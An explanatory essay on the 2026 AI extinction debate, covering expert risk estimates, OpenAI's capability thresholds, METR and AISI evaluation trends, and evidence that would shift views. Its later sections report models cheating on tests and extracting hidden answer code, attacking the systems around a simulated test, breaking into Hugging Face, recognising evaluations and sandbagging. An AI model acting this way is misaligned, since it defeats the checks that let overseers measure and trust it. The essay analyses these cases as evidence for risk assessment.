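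Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* adds important details that many headlines left out. Hubinger was giving a personal view, not a company estimate, and he meant future systems. He later said the risk from current models is low. He also said researchers don't yet have a plan for solving alignment for superintelligence.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 per cent was not an unreasonable estimate. Paul Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, but Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for slower development. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, agreed with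 only part of Coxon's warning, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*.

| Who | View | Which systems |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and companies are racing recklessly | Superhuman systems that he expects soon |
| Hubinger | More than 10% chance of extinction within ten years | Future superintelligence, not today's models |
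| Hinton | 10% is not unreasonable, but nobody knows how to estimate it | Systems that may soon be smarter than people |
| Christiano | Without better alignment we would permanently lose control, and most people could die | Superintelligence, if somebody builds it |
| Amodei | A swarm could take over the internet within months and cause billions of dollars of damage | Agents in the near future |
| Soares | Extinction is the most likely outcome | Superhuman AI built with present methods |
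| Marcus | Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon, but his account of the companies is plausible | Present systems and their near successors |
| LeCun | Far less likely than a nuclear holocaust | Future AI in general |

Most of these people aren't disagreeing about ChatGPT or Claude as they exist now. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* describes a similar pattern among contributors to MIT Technology Review. One said there is no realistic path from present abilities to everyone's death, while another was more cautious because people have wrongly dismissed some developments before. Both could be right, because the first describes today's abilities and the second warns against assuming they will stay the same.

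The percentages also refer to different events. Hubinger's is for the death of every human within a decade. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include a disaster that most people survive. Carlsmith's is for humanity permanently losing power by 2070, which people might also survive. Newspapers often list such figures together as "p(doom)", the probability of doom, but their average would not be the probability of any particular event.

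### Where the 10 per cent comes from

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's figure is not based on data and that its precision gives a wild claim false authority. (She also shortens his deadline from a decade to 2030.) Hinton partly agrees. He told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess, though he has himself offered 10 to 20 per cent. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two writers who have spent years examining predictions of environmental collapse say they distrust seemingly precise estimates of catastrophe. They recommend studying the steps that might lead to one, and accept that AI could do terrible damage without being conscious or independent.

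At Anthropic, Hubinger has seen how models behave in tests and how well the company's safety methods work, which bears on Carlsmith's third premise. His estimate also depends on whether governments would react in time and whether a virus could reach every island, and he learns much less about those questions from his work.

Events won't settle the matter soon either. Suppose one forecaster says there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years and another says 0.1 per cent, and you think they are equally likely to be right. If everyone is still alive after ten years, your confidence in the gloomier forecaster should fall only from 50 per cent to

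0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 47 per cent.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove them wrong. A bare percentage chance of extinction is hard to falsify, but some of the premises behind it are easier to test. For example, researchers can check whether a model behaves differently when it is being observed, or whether a new training method removes the problem.

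Carlsmith answers that people can't avoid making some judgement. A government that does nothing is in effect assuming that the risk is small, even if no minister writes down a number. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a laboratory "10 per cent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If Hubinger was using the number this way, he meant that he can't rule extinction out and doesn't consider it remote, a claim that is easier to defend than the number.

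Kapoor and Narayanan published their own essay that month. According to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), they didn't address the 10 per cent figure directly, but argued that AI safety can't depend on alignment alone. They said society also needs outside controls (such as sandboxes and human oversight), defensive uses of AI, and plans for recovering from successful attacks. People who disagree about the probability of extinction can still see the use of such plans, for example in keeping a hospital working when its computers fail.

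### Who gains from the story

Some critics think the companies benefit from talk of extinction. An essay in Prospect argues that the AI industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and that warnings of doom flatter these men as much as promises of paradise do. According to the essay, journalists greeted Coxon and Hubinger with awe and rarely asked what qualified them to predict the fate of humanity. The linguist Emily Bender says in the essay that "many different kinds of expertise" are needed to counter the companies' power.

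Some people with closer ties to the industry are also suspicious of these arguments. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments resemble science fiction and help leading laboratories recruit. David Sacks, an informal adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would burden its smaller competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI say their warnings and calls for regulation are sincere.

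The marketing theory fits some of the facts badly. Coxon gave up his job and accused both of his former employers of acting irresponsibly, and few companies would advertise a product by saying it might kill their customers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were also making these arguments long before companies sold chatbots. Even so, sincere people can be mistaken, particularly if they work with people who agree with them. Whether the argument is true doesn't depend on who profits from it, but the profit motive is still a good reason to want independent evidence, because a company controls what outsiders learn about its models.

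### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It compared the task to preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability, date or remedy, which helps explain why people who disagree about all three could sign it.

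That March, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote a well-known 2021 paper comparing language models to "stochastic parrots", had replied that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and ignored harm companies were already causing. They pointed to underpaid workers, the taking of other people's data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few firms. They wanted rules requiring those firms to disclose how they build their systems and to take responsibility for the results.

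In June the journal Nature told its readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday tomorrow "when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* challenges that editorial. It applies a common rule of risk management, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. The rule justifies giving extinction some attention, but it doesn't determine how much, or what should get less attention as a result. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* replies that the unknowns multiply so quickly in long forecasts that planning around them is impractical.

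*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests part of this dispute. It reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep them consistent. In the first experiment, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they rated how likely different outcomes were and how serious they would be. The third measured capability, likelihood and seriousness together.

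The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Across all groups in that experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

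This is good evidence that frightening headlines don't immediately distract people from present harms, but it can't show what happens after years of such headlines. Participants could also give every risk a high score, whereas a research council with £10 million or a parliamentary committee with 12 days for hearings has to divide its resources between topics such as deepfakes and superintelligence. To find out whether talk of extinction diverts money or law-making time from present harms, researchers would need to follow grants, bills and enforcement staff over several years, and estimate what would have happened without it. The total money and time available might even grow if worry about extinction leads a government to set up an AI regulator that also investigates nudifying apps. Hoes claims only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones,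 according to the University of Zurich.

Extinction may not be the best subject for people campaigning for new laws. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. According to Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci said she keeps hearing people debate mass unemployment against human extinction, but seldom hears about problems such as chatbot addiction. She said this after an audience member complained that everyone already knew about those immediate risks. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't settle that exchange, because they measured what the public worries about when surveyed, while Tufekci was talking about which subjects experts choose to discuss.

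## How far evidence about today's systems carries over to later ones

Most people in the extinction debate of autumn 2026 were talking about future AI systems, but nearly all the evidence comes from existing ones. People often make one of two bad inferences when relating that evidence to future systems.

### No catastrophe so far, and misbehaviour in tests

Predicting that later AI won't cause a catastrophe because AI hasn't caused one yet assumes that AI stays the same. The record is also short, since ChatGPT came out only four years ago. If generative AI had a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be about a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴) of four years without one. At 70 per cent a year, the chance of four such years would be less than 1 per cent. The record is therefore good evidence against a very high risk from the systems people have used so far, with the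 safeguards and access of those years, but weak evidence about a model with new abilities or an existing model once anyone can download it.

Models already cheat in tests, which shows that present training methods don't reliably produce the behaviour developers want. This supports Carlsmith's premise that alignment is hard, but it is hardly evidence for the last step of his argument, that humanity would lose control. For that to happen, later models would have to keep such tendencies despite developers' efforts to remove them, gain enough power to act on them, and defeat everyone who tried to stop them.

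METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR still found the result partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported open misbehaviour and so would probably also notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide their misbehaviour.

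If more misbehaviour and less misbehaviour can both be alarming, counting incidents won't show whether a model has improved. METR says investigators need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether it has, or is only getting better at avoiding detection.

### What "High" and "Critical" mean

Capability thresholds, such as Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, make the answer to "is AI dangerous?" depend on what a particular model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. It covers severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "High" capability makes an existing route to such harm significantly more dangerous, while a "Critical" one could open a new route with no ready precedent.

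These are the rules for cybersecurity. A "hardened" target is a well-defended one. A model reaches a level if it meets either of that level's two conditions.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| First condition | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, without human help |
| Second condition | Automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal |
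| What OpenAI must do | Have strong safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use | Have safeguards during development too, and halt development until it has specified adequate ones |

The framework tracks only harms that people could not already cause in the same way with existing tools (for example, those available in 2021). A fixed baseline like this prevents small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed, as they could if each model were compared only with the one before.

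### A precaution and a finding

A company can apply the safeguards for a given level because a model might have reached that level or because tests show that it has. OpenAI did so as a precaution in February 2026 and on the basis of test results in September.

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach its High level for cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model it treated as High, and it did so as a precaution. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise described the company as "treating" three more models as High.

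As another precaution, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Experts had set it to work on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into attacks. One attack took effect when the browser opened a web page file, and then ran commands on the computer itself.

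Astra also scored 100 per cent on a test of exploiting known flaws, but some of the material might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs web pages' code. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The step from High in February to Critical in September reflects a rise in both ability and certainty, so calculating a rate of progress from it would be a mistake. Critical also describes what the model can do with the right tools and access. OpenAI planned to give the strongest hacking abilities only to selected testers, and judged the safeguards on the public version sufficient for release.

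Outsiders can't fully check the finding, because the definition refers to "many" critical systems, while OpenAI's published examples mostly concern browsers and one operating system. High and Critical can also be hard to tell apart. In December 2025, OpenAI described High as including models that could develop working attacks on well-defended systems using unknown flaws, which sounds much like Critical.

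### Who decides, and who can change the rules

OpenAI sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed them. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside testers such as METR help, but METR notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block any METR conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't lead it to change any conclusions, but warns the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

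A company that sets its own safety rules can also change them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said in August that the company's framework would change to cover training as well as release. This change has good reasons behind it, since agents had broken into Hugging Face before any release. But The Decoder reports that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar protections, provided the overall risk doesn't increase. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

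In August, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, while smaller work continued. So a threshold can have real effects. However, OpenAI's rule to halt development at the Critical level lasts only until the company specifies safeguards that it judges adequate.

In late November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed thresholds that all laboratories would share, based partly on perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts text:

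perplexity = e^(average of −log p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Two models with the same perplexity could still differ greatly as hackers, depending on their later training and tools. InfoCom, a Greek technology site that relays a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare, and that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's.

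### METR's task lengths

The best-known measure of how fast models approach such levels is METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a set of mostly software tasks, gives agents several attempts at each, and fits this curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the value of t at which the agent succeeds half the time.

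METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data, put the horizon for 80 per cent success at only about 70 minutes. Extending the same curve to 99 per cent gives about 20 seconds. That figure is only an illustration, because METR has too few tasks to measure it reliably, but the 99 per cent horizon matters to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

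A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long an agent works alone, and agents usually finish much faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that the human times are closer to those of a newly hired contractor than of someone who knows the project, and that horizons in other fields can be very different.

METR now has few tasks long enough to measure the newest models. In January, METR (2026) reported that only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and that it had timed people on five of those. It considers results above 16 hours unreliable. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted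 them as successes. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that the people METR timed were a small, biased sample. These are good reasons to distrust the graph's specific figures in hours, but weaker reasons to doubt that models have improved, because newer models do better on the same tasks.

### One forecast, two doubling times

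METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With the January 2026 tasks, the doubling time was 196 days measured from 2019 but 89 days measured from 2024. To project forward from Opus 4.6:

horizon after d days = 12 hours × 2^(d ÷ doubling time)

| | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 89 days |
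|---|---|---|
| Growth over two years | 13-fold | 295-fold |
| Horizon in February 2028 | About 160 hours, or four working weeks | About 3,500 hours, or 1.8 working years |
| Reaches one working year (2,000 hours) | Early 2030 | Late 2027 |

The two forecasts differ by a factor of 22 after two years, although both rates come from the same organisation's data. The slower rate is based on a longer record. The faster one fits recent models better, but METR calculated it before correcting an error that had inflated some recent horizons by up to a quarter. An error in the starting value matters less, because halving it to six hours would delay each date by only one doubling time.

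Neither column forecasts catastrophe. An agent that could complete year-long programming tasks half the time would be remarkable, but the table can't show whether it would have harmful aims, access to anything important, or anyone watching it.

### The British cyber trend

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar method for hacking tasks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump.

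AISI also has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. The trend is good evidence that hacking ability grew quickly on self-contained problems, but it can't show how much harder a defended company network would be.

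### How tests mislead in both directions

A test can make a model look more dangerous than the product customers use. OpenAI's published hacking scores for Astra came from a version with special access, not the default one. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders. METR's tasks have clear goals that software can score, and agents do considerably worse when people judge the whole piece of work, as an employer would.

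Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. In its longer simulations, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that a higher limit would probably improve performance further. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should overcome sandbagging or assume the highest score the model could plausibly reach.

Another problem with tests of behaviour is that a model may recognise them. METR saw Sol reason about the test it was taking. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. Astra's result could mean that OpenAI trained it to respect limits, or that it recognised the test.

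Even without that suspicion, seeing no attempts doesn't prove that there is no risk. Suppose OpenAI had run 100 tests (an invented figure). A model that misbehaved 3 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of passing them all. At that rate, about 36 of 1,200 agents, roughly the number involved in July, would misbehave. A good result also may not carry over to the next version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards.

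### Dangerous in one field

Many arguments about the future concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do almost anything a person can. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a model could help an expert make a new biological weapon, or carry out damaging cyberattacks, while being mediocre at everything else, but it accepts that losing control of AI depends on general ability.

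This is a sound point about what a catastrophe would require, and OpenAI's thresholds reflect it. OpenAI rates each field separately, and it rated GPT-5.6 High for cybersecurity and biology but not for self-improvement. But the argument doesn't show that a model has reached a catastrophic level in any field. In biology especially, the evidence suggests that large practical obstacles remain.

Saying that "AGI is decades away" doesn't address a worry about hacking. Not every worry about AGI depends on its arriving soon, either. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that the case for concern "isn't about imminence".

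### What AI Impacts asked researchers

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW, a Washington state broadcaster, that the median AI researcher surveyed by the research group AI Impacts sees roughly a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone if people go on developing it. But the survey questions covered disempowerment, which people could survive, as well as extinction. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median probability was 5 per cent for future AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". It was 10 per cent among a separate group who were asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI.

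Those two answers are also hard to reconcile. Losing control is only one way that AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet respondents gave a higher number when the question specified loss of control, which suggests that many of them had no settled estimate.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive don't establish how far evidence about today's systems applies to later ones. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Obsolete that most predictions put AGI between a few years and 20 years away.

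A researcher could expect AGI within ten years and still put the chance that AI will ruin humanity at only 5 per cent, because when AGI will arrive is a separate question from whether people could control it. Neither estimate shows when a model might become dangerous in a single field.

### Observations that would change minds

An observation helps decide between two views only if it is more likely under one than the other. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is useful here because the two groups that wrote it disagree so strongly about the long run. "AI 2027" is a forecast in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. When the essay was written in 2025, the AI 2027 team's median dates for "strong AGI" ranged from 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change, limited by how quickly people can adopt AI and learn from using it.

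Both groups expect AI to beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, so another record score should barely change which view anyone holds. Neither group would be very surprised if an agent still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They also agree that alignment is unsolved and that current AI must not control critical systems on its own.

Researchers disagree about what happens when AI does AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think obstacles outside the laboratory would limit the effects, but admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI repeatedly improves itself. They also accept that strong AGI in widespread use within a decade would mean their view was wrong. One way to measure repeated self-improvement is OpenAI's Critical level, which is reached when a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several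 months.

Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, so evidence that AI has them would matter too. The table lists other results that would be relevant to the disputes in this section.

| Observation | How it should change a reader's view |
|---|---|
| AI does most AI research, and progress stays about five times faster than in 2024 | Much more weight on a rapid transition |
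| AI does most AI research, but progress hardly speeds up | More weight on Narayanan and Kapoor's bottlenecks |
| An agent copies itself to outside computers, pays for them and resists removal by a competent team | Much more concern about losing control |
| Models that succeed on undefended networks usually fail against active defenders | Less concern about today's hacking scores |
| Investigators find that a model behaved well only because it recognised its tests | More concern about alignment, and less trust in earlier good results |
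| Several generations of more capable models stay within their limits in real work, and investigators with deep access find nothing hidden | Less concern about alignment |

Some of these events would happen first inside a company, where the public couldn't see them. Both groups therefore want independent auditors and protection for whistleblowers, and they want companies to quickly publish their safety incidents and the abilities of their newest models.
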